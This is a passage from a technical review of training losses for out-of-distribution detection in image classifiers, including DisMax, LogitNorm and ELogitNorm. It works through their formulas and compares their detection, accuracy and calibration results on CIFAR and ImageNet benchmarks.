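The same confusion affects a claim about loss surfaces, which are plots of how the loss changes as the weights move away from their final values. Macêdo and colleagues plotted them for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the softmax loss, IsoMax+ and DisMax, and found the gentlest slopes with DisMax. They conclude that better detection requires a less steep loss surface, but three losses are too few to establish this. Also, DisMax without tiled images has the same surface as IsoMax+, so any difference between those two plots must come from the augmentation or from where training ended.

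### The composite score

For detection, DisMax combines the largest enhanced logit, the mean enhanced logit and the entropy H of the network's probabilities:

$$S(x) = \max_j L_j^{+} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k^{+} - H .$$

Higher scores indicate ID inputs. The largest enhanced logit belongs to the nearest prototype, so it equals −(D_min + D̄), where D_min is the smallest distance. The mean enhanced logit contains the average distance twice, once as the average of the individual distances and once as the amount added to each, so it equals −2D̄. The whole score is therefore

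$$S(x) = -\bigl(D_{\min} + 3\bar D\bigr) - H .$$

The weight of 3 follows from this calculation and has no separate justification. With the plain distances of IsoMax+, the average would have a weight of 1 in the same formula.

In an example with ten classes and a distance scale of 1, one image is at distance 0.5 from one prototype and 1.4 from the other nine, and another is at 1.1 from one and 1.4 from the rest. Their composite scores are −6.68 and −7.51. The smallest distance accounts for 0.60 of the 0.83 difference, the average distance for 0.18 and the entropy for 0.05, so the composite score here is mostly the minimum-distance score with small corrections.

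The average contributes only if the prototypes lie to one side. For unit vectors, the average squared distance from a feature to all the prototypes is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\|\hat f - \hat p_k\bigr\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\hat f \cdot \bar p ,$$

where p̄ is the average of the normalized prototypes. If the prototypes are evenly spread around the origin, p̄ is zero and the average squared distance is 2 for every input. The average of the unsquared distances can then vary only slightly. With ten classes, it is 1.34 for a feature on a prototype and 1.41 for a feature at right angles to all of them. With a hundred classes, the two figures differ by less than 0.01, so even tripled the average adds almost nothing.

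The trained networks don't seem to have evenly spread prototypes. Macêdo and colleagues plotted distances for CIFAR-10 and found that even the prototypes of other classes were usually nearer to ID images than to OOD images. If the ten prototypes were evenly spread, the opposite could easily happen, because an ID feature on its own prototype would be 1.49 from the others, while an OOD feature at right angles to them would be 1.41 away. Their finding suggests that the prototypes share a common direction and that ID features point that way more than OOD features do. The average distance reflects this difference, while the minimum distance mostly measures closeness to one class.

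The fixed entropic scale E affects how inputs rank under the composite score, though not under the minimum distance alone. The distances in the composite score include the distance scale a, and their size relative to the entropy affects the ranking. Suppose training needs E|a| = 20. With E = 10, the distance scale is 2, but with E = 5 it would be 4, which would double the distances in the score and also change the entropy.

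### What each part adds on CIFAR-100

The table gives TNR@TPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Macêdo and colleagues classify TinyImageNet and LSUN as far from the training data, and SVHN as very far. The DisMax networks in the table were trained with tiled images.

| Network | Loss and score | TinyImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Softmax, maximum probability | 18.1% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
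| DenseNet | IsoMax+, minimum distance | 71.6% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| DenseNet | DisMax, minimum distance | 97.7% | 98.5% | 57.9% |
| DenseNet | DisMax, composite | 99.0% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Softmax, maximum probability | 20.6% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| ResNet-34 | IsoMax+, minimum distance | 43.3% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34 | DisMax, minimum distance | 79.9% | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-34 | DisMax, composite | 85.4% | 86.4% | 48.5% |
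| Wide ResNet | Softmax, maximum probability | 26.7% | 28.7% | 15.8% |
| Wide ResNet | IsoMax+, minimum distance | 66.9% | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Wide ResNet | DisMax, minimum distance | 92.3% | 95.2% | 56.8% |
| Wide ResNet | DisMax, composite | 96.3% | 97.8% | 65.6% |

With the minimum-distance score, DisMax gained 25 to 40 points over IsoMax+ on TinyImageNet and LSUN. Because the added mean cancels in training, these gains must come mainly from the tiled images. The composite score added another one to six points.

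On SVHN, however, DisMax with the minimum-distance score did worse than IsoMax+ on two of the three networks and no better on the third. The composite score made up for this, but DisMax's final results were within five points of IsoMax+'s.

Training a DenseNet on tiled images cancelled the composite score's gain in detecting house numbers. With that score, the DenseNet flagged 92.9% of the house numbers when trained without tiled images, but only 66.6% when trained with them. Training without tiled images is mathematically the same as training IsoMax+, which flagged 67.1%, so the rise to 92.9% comes from the composite score, apart from differences between runs.

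The cause is unclear. Tiling may train the network to assign recognizable class combinations to patterns it would otherwise treat as unfamiliar, but that would not explain why detection of TinyImageNet and LSUN improved so much. The ablation doesn't support Macêdo and colleagues' statement that its conclusions are "essentially true" for every kind of OOD image.

This weakness is hard to see in their main comparison with other methods, which reports SVHN results as the area under the precision-recall curve. By that measure, the DenseNet scores 97.4% with IsoMax+ and 96.4% with DisMax. Even with the softmax loss it scores 87.5%, although that network flags only 19.8% of the SVHN images at the usual threshold.

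Tiled images were less of a problem with CIFAR-10 as the training set. The ResNet-34 flagged 82.4% of SVHN with IsoMax+ and 91.2% with DisMax and the composite score, but the IsoMax+ results varied widely between runs. For the wide ResNet, the rate fell from 96.3% to 92.8%. The composite score changed the far-OOD results by at most 1.3 points on any network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Is DisMax still only a loss replacement?

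DisMax needs the two changed lines of code that IsoMax+ needs, plus one more in the training loop. According to its code page, *Efficiently Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation by Replacing the Loss*, the extra line passes each batch of images and labels through a preprocessing function before the network receives it. This function is part of the loss object, so users don't have to write it, but it changes the training data.

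Tiling is a small practical burden because it adds no images to a batch and uses no extra memory, and inference still takes only one forward pass. But it makes the method less general, since four medical records or four sentences can't be tiled as naturally as four photographs. Users with such data would have to leave out the penalty, which turns training back into IsoMax+.

They would also have to decide when to leave tiling out for images. Macêdo and colleagues omitted it for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 because they considered the network very small and the number of examples per class large. They give no threshold for either, so tiling is in effect an on/off setting, and testing both options requires training twice.

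The paper always sets the penalty's weight to 1, so a user trains only one network. Macêdo's thesis instead describes choosing the weight that gives the lowest ECE after temperature calibration. This uses only ID data but requires training a network for each candidate weight.

It is harder to choose the score in advance. Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it, need different scores. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the composite score detected slightly more house numbers than the minimum distance but slightly fewer CIFAR-100 images. For the wide ResNet, the reverse was true.

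These differences are small, and using the composite score everywhere avoids tuning. Choosing the best score for each kind of outlier would normally require examples of it, which the seamless conditions rule out.

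## Logit normalization, with and without a tuned temperature

Unlike the cosine and distance losses, which replace the linear layer, logit normalization (LogitNorm) keeps that layer and changes only how training uses its logits. Wei and colleagues designed it so that training could not lower the loss just by increasing the norm of the logit vector.

### How LogitNorm works

Let z be the vector of logits and ‖z‖ its length. During training, LogitNorm divides the logits by their length and by a temperature τ, a small constant:

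$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(\tau\|z\|)}} .$$

The divided logits always have length 1/τ, so training can lower the loss only by changing their direction. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) point in the same direction, so they have the same loss. With τ = 0.04, both give the first class a probability of 0.99999.

After training, the network computes probabilities directly from the logits z, without dividing them, and the OOD score is the ordinary maximum probability. Inference takes the same steps as in a softmax-trained network, so it is just as fast.

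### Why the temperature must be small

Wei and colleagues proved that the loss for any input has a lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L} \ge \log\bigl(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-2/\tau}\bigr) .$$

The divided logits have length 1/τ, so each lies between −1/τ and 1/τ. The lower bound on the loss assumes the best imaginable case, in which the true class has 1/τ and every other class has −1/τ. With ten classes and τ = 1, the bound is 0.797, so the true class's probability can't exceed 0.45, the same limit as for unscaled cosines.

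The true minimum is higher, because a vector of length 1/τ can't have all its coordinates at these extremes at once. The best it can do is give every wrong class the same slightly negative logit. The loss is then

$$\log\Bigl(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{K/(K-1)}}\Bigr) .$$

For ten classes and τ = 1, the minimum loss is 1.42, which corresponds to a probability of 0.24 for the true class. Guessing uniformly has a loss of 2.30, so even perfect training would remove less than half of that loss. With τ = 0.04, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is effectively zero.

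A very small temperature causes the opposite problem. With τ = 0.001, a lead of only 0.01 for the true class in the normalized logits is enough to reduce the loss to 0.0004, so training would do little to separate the directions further.

Wei and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.001 to 0.05 and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10. They compared the values on images of Gaussian noise, so they needed no real outliers, but each value required a full training run. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and hope that later work will set τ automatically. LogitNorm as published therefore does not meet the no-tuning condition.

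LogitNorm might not need extra tuning if τ is fixed at 0.04. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) used that value for three kinds of network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With maximum probability as the score, LogitNorm beat the softmax loss in all six combinations. This is some evidence that 0.04 also works for new networks, though only on small images.

### Short logits are not enough

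Wei and colleagues tried penalizing logit length by adding λ‖z‖ to the ordinary cross-entropy, where λ sets the penalty's strength, but this made detection worse. The table compares the three losses for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR95 is an average over six OOD datasets, and the logit lengths are averages over test images.

| Loss | FPR95 | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, SVHN | SVHN length relative to CIFAR-10 |
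|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 49.5% | 12.80 | 10.91 | 85% |
| Softmax with length penalty | 57.6% | 1.90 | 1.74 | 92% |
| LogitNorm | 15.7% | 1.48 | 0.49 | 33% |

The penalty and LogitNorm both shortened the logits. LogitNorm made them much shorter for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, while the penalty brought the two lengths closer together. A stronger penalty sometimes prevented training from converging.

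At these average logit lengths, a LogitNorm network can't give any class a probability above 0.35 for a CIFAR-10 image or 0.16 for a house number. Its raw probabilities are therefore far too low for a classifier that is right about 95% of the time, but they are usually higher for CIFAR-10 images than for house numbers. As with IsoMax, the large scale is used only in training, where the logits have length 25 instead of about 1.5.

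The shorter length of OOD logits is harder to explain, since the LogitNorm loss does not depend on logit length. Wei and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. Regmi and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images have short features because they activate few of the patterns the network learned. If so, the softmax loss probably hides the difference by lengthening the logits of nearly every image.

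*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) objects that LogitNorm gives the logit vector the same length for every training image. The model is then trained to fit images with ambiguous content or doubtful labels as closely as clear ones, which may still make it overconfident. This objection concerns mistakes on known classes more than OOD detection.

### Detection results for LogitNorm

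The table gives the FPR95 for wide ResNets. The score is the maximum probability for both losses, and each result comes from five runs. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are all sets of scene photographs.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| SVHN | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
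| LSUN, cropped | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
| LSUN, resized | 42.5% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| iSUN | 46.6% | 12.3% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Places365 | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Average | 49.5% | 15.7% | 79.8% | 58.5% |

For CIFAR-10, LogitNorm more than halved the share of missed images on every dataset except Places365. For CIFAR-100, most of the average gain came from SVHN and the cropped LSUN photographs, and the result for Places365 barely changed. The CIFAR-10 gains were similar with two other networks. The FPR95 fell from 47.7% to 15.8% for a ResNet-34 and from 50.4% to 18.6% for a DenseNet.

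The energy score provides part of this gain without retraining. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and it takes the length of the logit vector into account. With this score, the softmax-trained wide ResNet missed 26.8% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 instead of 49.5%. LogitNorm with maximum probability was still eleven percentage points better.

### T2FNorm and the role of length

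Regmi and colleagues' T2FNorm normalizes the feature f instead of the logits. During training and classification, the linear layer receives f/(τ‖f‖), with τ fixed at 0.1. For the OOD score, the layer receives f/τ, so the score can depend on the feature's length.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using T2FNorm, the average feature length was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images, a ratio of 6.0. The ratio was 2.8 with LogitNorm and 1.1 with the softmax loss. FPR95 was 19.7% with T2FNorm, 22.1% with LogitNorm and 53.4% with the softmax loss.

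Regmi and colleagues then kept the normalization when computing the score, and the FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%. This is a fairly clean test of the role of length, because normalization barely changed the ID features, whose length was already close to 1, but made the OOD features almost seven times longer. Most of T2FNorm's advantage over the softmax loss therefore comes from OOD features being shorter than ID features, the same signal that Noh and colleagues used with a cosine loss.

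The temperature is a fixed constant here, since the same value was used for all six combinations of network and training set. Regmi and colleagues report good results for any value between 0.05 and 1, so a user could reasonably use their value.

### Two kinds of collapse

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, argue that LogitNorm damages the features. They describe two kinds of collapse:

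- In dimensional collapse, the features vary along only a few directions. Ding and colleagues measured the variation of CIFAR-10 features in a ResNet-18 and found that with LogitNorm it was close to zero in many directions.
- In origin collapse, OOD features gather near the zero vector. Ding and colleagues made this visible by training a network whose feature has only two coordinates and plotting SVHN images alongside CIFAR-10 images.

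They link both to LogitNorm by arguing that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector. Dividing by the logit length is then much like dividing by the feature length, so the loss depends on distance from the origin. Their plots support this proportionality for trained networks, but it doesn't hold for every feature vector. With 512 feature coordinates and ten classes, a feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

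Origin collapse seems to be the reason LogitNorm works rather than a defect. Maximum probability can flag OOD inputs only if their logits have small norms, and T2FNorm detects OOD images better than LogitNorm while placing their features even closer to the origin.

Ding and colleagues have better support for their claim that LogitNorm works poorly with some post-hoc scores. Regmi and colleagues had found the same with DICE, a score that ignores the less important weights of the linear layer. Averaged over three networks trained on CIFAR-10, DICE's FPR95 was 34.5% with the softmax loss, 55.3% with LogitNorm and 20.1% with T2FNorm. Origin collapse can't explain this pattern, since T2FNorm has more of it. Regmi and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's poor result to the linear layer's weights, which LogitNorm makes small and similar to each other, so that unimportant features still affect the logits.

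Dimensional collapse may contribute, but some of it is normal even with the softmax loss. Under neural collapse, each class's features gather at their mean, and the means of ten classes span only nine dimensions. Researchers disagree about whether collapse harms detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites work by Haas and colleagues in which normalizing features brought on neural collapse earlier and improved detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that features close to neural collapse make detection harder.

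### Dividing by the distance to decision boundaries

Ding and colleagues' own loss, ELogitNorm, replaces τ‖z‖ with the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes consists of the features that give both the same logit. If c is the predicted class, the distance from a feature f to its boundary with class i is the difference between their logits divided by the distance between their weight vectors. The average over the other classes is

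$$D(f) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne c} \frac{z_c - z_i}{\|w_c - w_i\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/D(f)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/D(f)}} .$$

Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1, spread evenly around a circle, and no biases. A feature of length 3 that points along the first weight vector has logits of 3, −1.5 and −1.5. It is 2.60 away from the boundary between the first class and each of the others. Dividing the logits by this distance gives 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58, so the first class has a probability of 0.74. A feature ten times longer has the same probability, because its logits and distances are also ten times larger.

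As with LogitNorm, the division happens only in training. It adds little computation, because the distances between weight vectors are the same for every image in a batch. Memory may be a bigger concern, because the published code stores the difference between every pair of weight vectors, which takes about 8 GB for 1,000 classes and 2,048-dimensional features. A user could avoid storing these differences by computing the distances from inner products.

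In Ding and colleagues' measurements, features vary more evenly across directions with ELogitNorm, which suggests that this loss avoids collapse. Their argument about where the divisors are zero is weaker. They argue that for a ResNet-18 with ten classes, D(f) is zero on a space of 503 dimensions, whereas LogitNorm's divisor is zero only at the origin. That is true of the length of the feature, but LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, which is zero on a space of 502 dimensions. The two losses therefore hardly differ in this respect.

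### Where the temperature went

ELogitNorm has no τ, and Ding and colleagues call it hyperparameter-free. The temperature has moved into the weights of the linear layer. Ignoring biases, multiply every weight vector by a number a. The logits grow by a factor of a, but D(f) stays the same, because its numerators and denominators grow equally:

$$\frac{z_j}{D(f)} \;\to\; \frac{a\,z_j}{D(f)} .$$

Longer weights therefore act like a lower temperature. In the three-class example, doubling the weights raises the first class's probability from 0.74 to 0.94. With LogitNorm, doubling them would not change the probabilities, because LogitNorm divides the logits by their length, which would also double.

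The correspondence is exact if all pairs of weight vectors are the same distance n apart. The lowest possible loss for a correctly classified image is then

$$\log\bigl(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-n}\bigr),$$

which equals LogitNorm's minimum when n is √(K/(K−1))/τ. For ten classes, τ = 0.04 corresponds to a distance of about 26. Both losses reach their minimum when all the wrong classes have equal logits, so they favour the same arrangement. ELogitNorm's advantage might then come partly from its adjustable temperature. Training LogitNorm with a learned τ would help to separate the two effects.

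A network can learn the length of its weights from ID data, so in principle ELogitNorm needs no temperature search. But weight decay shortens the weights, which raises the temperature. According to the supplement, computing the distances between weight vectors requires no backpropagation. If the code treats these distances as constants, the gradient neither lengthens nor shortens the weights overall, and their length depends on the balance between the learning rate and weight decay. Ding and colleagues used the same initial learning rate and weight decay for all their ResNet-18 networks, so their results don't show how much these settings matter.

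The formula also doesn't work for classifiers with only two classes, because the difference between the divided logits then always equals the distance between the two weight vectors, whatever the feature is. The loss depends only on whether the answer is right, so the earlier layers get no gradient.

### Detection results for ELogitNorm

Ding and colleagues tested far-OOD detection with the OpenOOD benchmark. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the full 1,000 classes for 30 epochs. The table gives the average FPR95 with maximum probability as the score.

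| Trained on | Softmax | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 53.6% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 35.4% | 26.1% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 51.5% | 31.3% | 27.7% |

The paper reports an average of 13.7% for ELogitNorm on CIFAR-10, but its figures for the four OOD datasets average 14.4%. The two losses are effectively tied there. ELogitNorm's lead is clearest on CIFAR-100, although its gain over the softmax loss comes almost entirely from images of digits. The FPR95 fell from 57.2% to 30.9% on MNIST and from 59.1% to 37.7% on SVHN, but rose from 61.9% to 64.3% on textures. The ImageNet results are more encouraging because the FPR95 fell on all three far-OOD datasets, which contain natural photographs and textures.

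ELogitNorm also changes how well post-hoc scores work. The next table gives the far-OOD FPR95 for six of them. ReAct clips unusually large feature coordinates, and SCALE rescales the features. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, fDBD uses distances to decision boundaries, and GEN is a variant of entropy.

| Score | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm | ImageNet-200, softmax | ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm |
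|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 31.7% | 14.4% | 58.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| ReAct | 44.9% | 13.7% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| KNN | 24.3% | 15.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| GEN | 34.7% | 14.0% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| fDBD | 23.8% | 12.6% | 54.0% | 44.5% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| SCALE | 67.5% | 13.2% | 54.1% | 45.7% | 26.5% | 21.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the six scores ranged from 23.8% to 67.5% with the softmax loss but only from 12.6% to 15.6% with ELogitNorm. This helps someone who can't test scores on real outliers, since a poor choice would make little difference. On ImageNet-200 the choice still matters, and ELogitNorm barely changed the results for ReAct or fDBD. Several scores also became worse at detecting near-OOD images on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

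### Other recent losses without outlier data

Some newer losses use the order of the logits instead of the length of the logit vector. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a network usually ranks the wrong classes in a typical order. For a picture of a cat, "dog" tends to come second and "ship" much lower. An OOD image may get a high probability for "cat", but the other classes are less likely to follow the typical order.

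RankOOD first trains an ordinary network and finds the typical order for each class. It then trains a second network with the cross-entropy plus a ranking loss. If π(1), π(2) and so on are the classes in their typical order, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{z_{\pi(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{z_{\pi(j)}}} .$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy for the next class after the top class is removed, and each later term removes one more class in the same way. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and ship, the terms are 0.17, 0.31 and 0.

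RankOOD trains without outliers, but it doesn't meet the no-tuning condition because the weight of its ranking loss varies by training set (0.8 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for the third). Its OOD score also has weights that a regression fits to separate ID from OOD validation images, so the complete method still needs examples of outliers.

RankOOD's single order for each class ignores differences between images, and the method often lowers accuracy. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) address this with PL-KD, which takes its targets from the first network's probabilities for each image. PL-KD was up to 5.3 points more accurate than RankOOD, and on CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was roughly half that of the softmax loss for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. It still requires training two networks, but inference needs only the second.

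*BootOOD* (2025) again uses feature length to detect OOD inputs. It creates artificial outlier features from ID data and trains the network to make them shorter than real ID features and point them away from the known classes. BootOOD trains for short OOD features directly, whereas LogitNorm and T2FNorm produce them as a side effect.

Changing the loss doesn't always improve detection. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three general-purpose alternatives in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They used a ResNet-18 on OpenOOD and found cross-entropy the most consistent. One alternative computes logits from distances to prototypes, as IsoMax does, and adds a small penalty that pulls features towards them. Its far-OOD AUROC was slightly higher than that of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (91.3% against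 91.0%) but lower on ImageNet-200 (89.7% against 91.2%). The lack of a clear gain is unsurprising, because this loss squares its distances, which makes its output layer equivalent to a linear one.

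## Effects on accuracy and calibration

On CIFAR-10, most replacement losses change classification accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The differences are larger on datasets with 100 or more classes, where Scaled Cosine and Generalized ODIN lose the most accuracy. A LogitNorm network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly has an average confidence of only about 28%, so users need to rescale its logits before treating its probabilities as confidences.

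### Accuracy side by side

Each row of the table compares a replacement loss with a softmax-trained network of the same type from the same set of experiments. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because training settings differed. The Generalized ODIN rows report the cosine variant, and the DisMax networks were trained on tiled images except where marked.

| Loss | Network | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, new loss | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, new loss |
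|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Cosine | DenseNet | 95.1% | 94.9% | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| Scaled Cosine | Large wide ResNet | 96.0% | 95.7% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| Generalized ODIN | DenseNet | 95.2% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Generalized ODIN | ResNet-34 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| Generalized ODIN, benchmark run | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 94.7% | 77.3% | 74.5% |
| IsoMax | DenseNet | 95.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 77.3% |
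| IsoMax | ResNet-110 | 94.4% | 94.5% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| IsoMax+ | DenseNet | 95.3% | 95.3% | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| IsoMax+ | ResNet-110 | 94.4% | 94.6% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| IsoMax+, later run | DenseNet | 95.2% | 95.1% | 77.3% | 76.9% |
| IsoMax+, later run | ResNet-34 | 95.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| IsoMax+, later run | Large wide ResNet | 96.2% | 96.0% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| DisMax | DenseNet | 95.2% | 95.1% (no tiles) | 77.3% | 79.4% |
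| DisMax | ResNet-34 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| DisMax | Large wide ResNet | 96.2% | 97.0% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| LogitNorm, original paper | Small wide ResNet | 94.8% | 94.7% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| LogitNorm, 100 epochs | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| LogitNorm, 200 epochs | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| ELogitNorm, 100 epochs | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 77.3% | 76.7% |
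| ELogitNorm, 200 epochs | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

Scaled Cosine's accuracy drops most on CIFAR-100 with the wide ResNet, where Techapanurak and colleagues report a loss of 2.5 points, or about 13% more mistakes. Generalized ODIN lost 2.7 points with a ResNet-34. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports a similar drop after retraining Generalized ODIN with a ResNet-18. It also reports drops of 1.8 points on ImageNet-200 and 1.3 on ImageNet.

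Hsu and colleagues suspect that the divisor in Generalized ODIN gives the network another way to fit the training labels. Macêdo and Ludermir also blame overfitting by the added layer. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-34, the variants with the three different numerators all lost between 2.3 and 2.7 points of accuracy, so the divisor they share is a more likely cause than the angle used in the cosine variant. Heavy dropout reduced the cosine variant's drop in accuracy to one point, which also suggests overfitting. But IsoMax+ can also lose more than a point, although it adds only a single learned scale and no layer.

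A small loss of accuracy matters less when OOD inputs are more common. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full Generalized ODIN method lost 1.1 points of accuracy, but the share of house numbers it flagged rose by 58 points. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are house numbers, the method flags 58 more of them but misclassifies about 109 more ordinary images. If missing an OOD input is as harmful as misclassifying an ordinary image, the method is worthwhile only when OOD inputs make up more than about 2% of inputs.

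### IsoMax+ and the one percent rule

In the paper that introduced IsoMax+, networks trained with it were never more than 0.2 points less accurate than those trained with the softmax loss, well within Macêdo and Ludermir's limit of a one percent drop. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 was 1.2 points more accurate with IsoMax+.

In the later tables, which Macêdo and colleagues published with DisMax, three combinations of model and dataset break the rule. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 77.7% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.6% to 63.7% on TinyImageNet. A wide ResNet's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 67.0% to 65.9%. The drops of 1.1 and 1.2 points are close enough to the limit that they might fall within it in another set of runs. The drop of 1.9 points is much larger than the variation between runs.

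The figures above count one percent as one percentage point. If the rule means one percent of the softmax network's accuracy, it is stricter, and the DenseNet on TinyImageNet also fails, with a drop from 61.1% to 60.2%. Macêdo and Ludermir left Scaled Cosine and Generalized ODIN out of their direct comparison because those methods reduce accuracy. Applied consistently, the same rule would now exclude IsoMax+. A more accurate claim is that IsoMax+ usually lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and occasionally by up to two.

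### DisMax gains accuracy from tiled images

DisMax appears to be the exception, gaining 2.1 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-100. The TinyImageNet results make it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the tiled training images.

| Network | Softmax | IsoMax+ | DisMax, no tiles | DisMax, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 61.1% | 60.2% | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 65.6% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
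| Large wide ResNet | 67.0% | 65.9% | 65.8% | 68.8% |

Without tiles, DisMax is less accurate than the softmax loss on all three networks and about as accurate as IsoMax+, which has the same training loss in exact arithmetic. The gains therefore come from the tiles, which might help other losses just as much. Macêdo and colleagues trained a softmax ResNet-34 on tiled CIFAR-100 images and report its detection results but not its accuracy.

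The tiles can also make detection worse. For the ResNet-34 trained on TinyImageNet, they raised accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 96.9% to 83.1%.

### Conflicting results for LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm had almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.1 points with a ResNet-34 and fell by 0.2 points with a DenseNet. Ding and colleagues, who developed ELogitNorm, describe "a clear degradation" in LogitNorm's accuracy on all three of their datasets. Their 100-epoch figures for the softmax loss and LogitNorm match those in *OpenOOD v1.5* to two decimal places, so these two sets of results should count as one experiment.

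In that experiment, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-10 drop amounts to 15% more mistakes. With 200 epochs of training, the gap narrowed on CIFAR-10 but widened to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark's ImageNet results, LogitNorm was slightly more accurate than the softmax loss, at 76.5% against 76.2%. The difference in accuracy seems to depend on the network and training schedule, and LogitNorm can't be relied on to stay within a point of the softmax loss.

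ELogitNorm's accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the softmax loss's in all six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest accuracy only after 200 epochs, and by only 0.01 points, though Ding and colleagues say it has the highest accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Their detection experiments used networks trained for 100 epochs, or 90 on ImageNet-200, so the accuracies from the shorter runs are the ones that correspond to the detection results.

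Ding and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-200 networks on altered images of the known classes, including corrupted photographs and drawings. Accuracy was 43.9% with the softmax loss, 44.2% with LogitNorm and 44.9% with ELogitNorm. The new losses did not lower accuracy on these images, but it remained far below the accuracy of about 86% on ordinary test images.

### Why the raw probabilities are too low

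The IsoMax losses and LogitNorm enlarge the logits only during training. The loss can therefore become small while the unscaled logits are still close together, which leaves the final probabilities spread over many classes.

IsoMax produces low-confidence predictions by design. Macêdo and colleagues write that they aim to make the entropy as high as possible, not to produce calibrated probabilities. LogitNorm also lowers confidence, as a side effect. Wei and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 image and one OOD image that both received a confidence of 1.0 from a softmax-trained network. A LogitNorm network gave them 0.66 and 0.14, respectively.

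For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 66.95% with LogitNorm and 3.20% with cross-entropy. When a network is underconfident throughout, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence. The LogitNorm network's accuracy was 94.7%, so its average confidence must be about 28%, and the score for the image that received 0.66 was unusually high. On CIFAR-100, the ECE with LogitNorm was 70.45%, which implies an average confidence of about 5% at an accuracy of about 75%.

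### One temperature corrects most of the error

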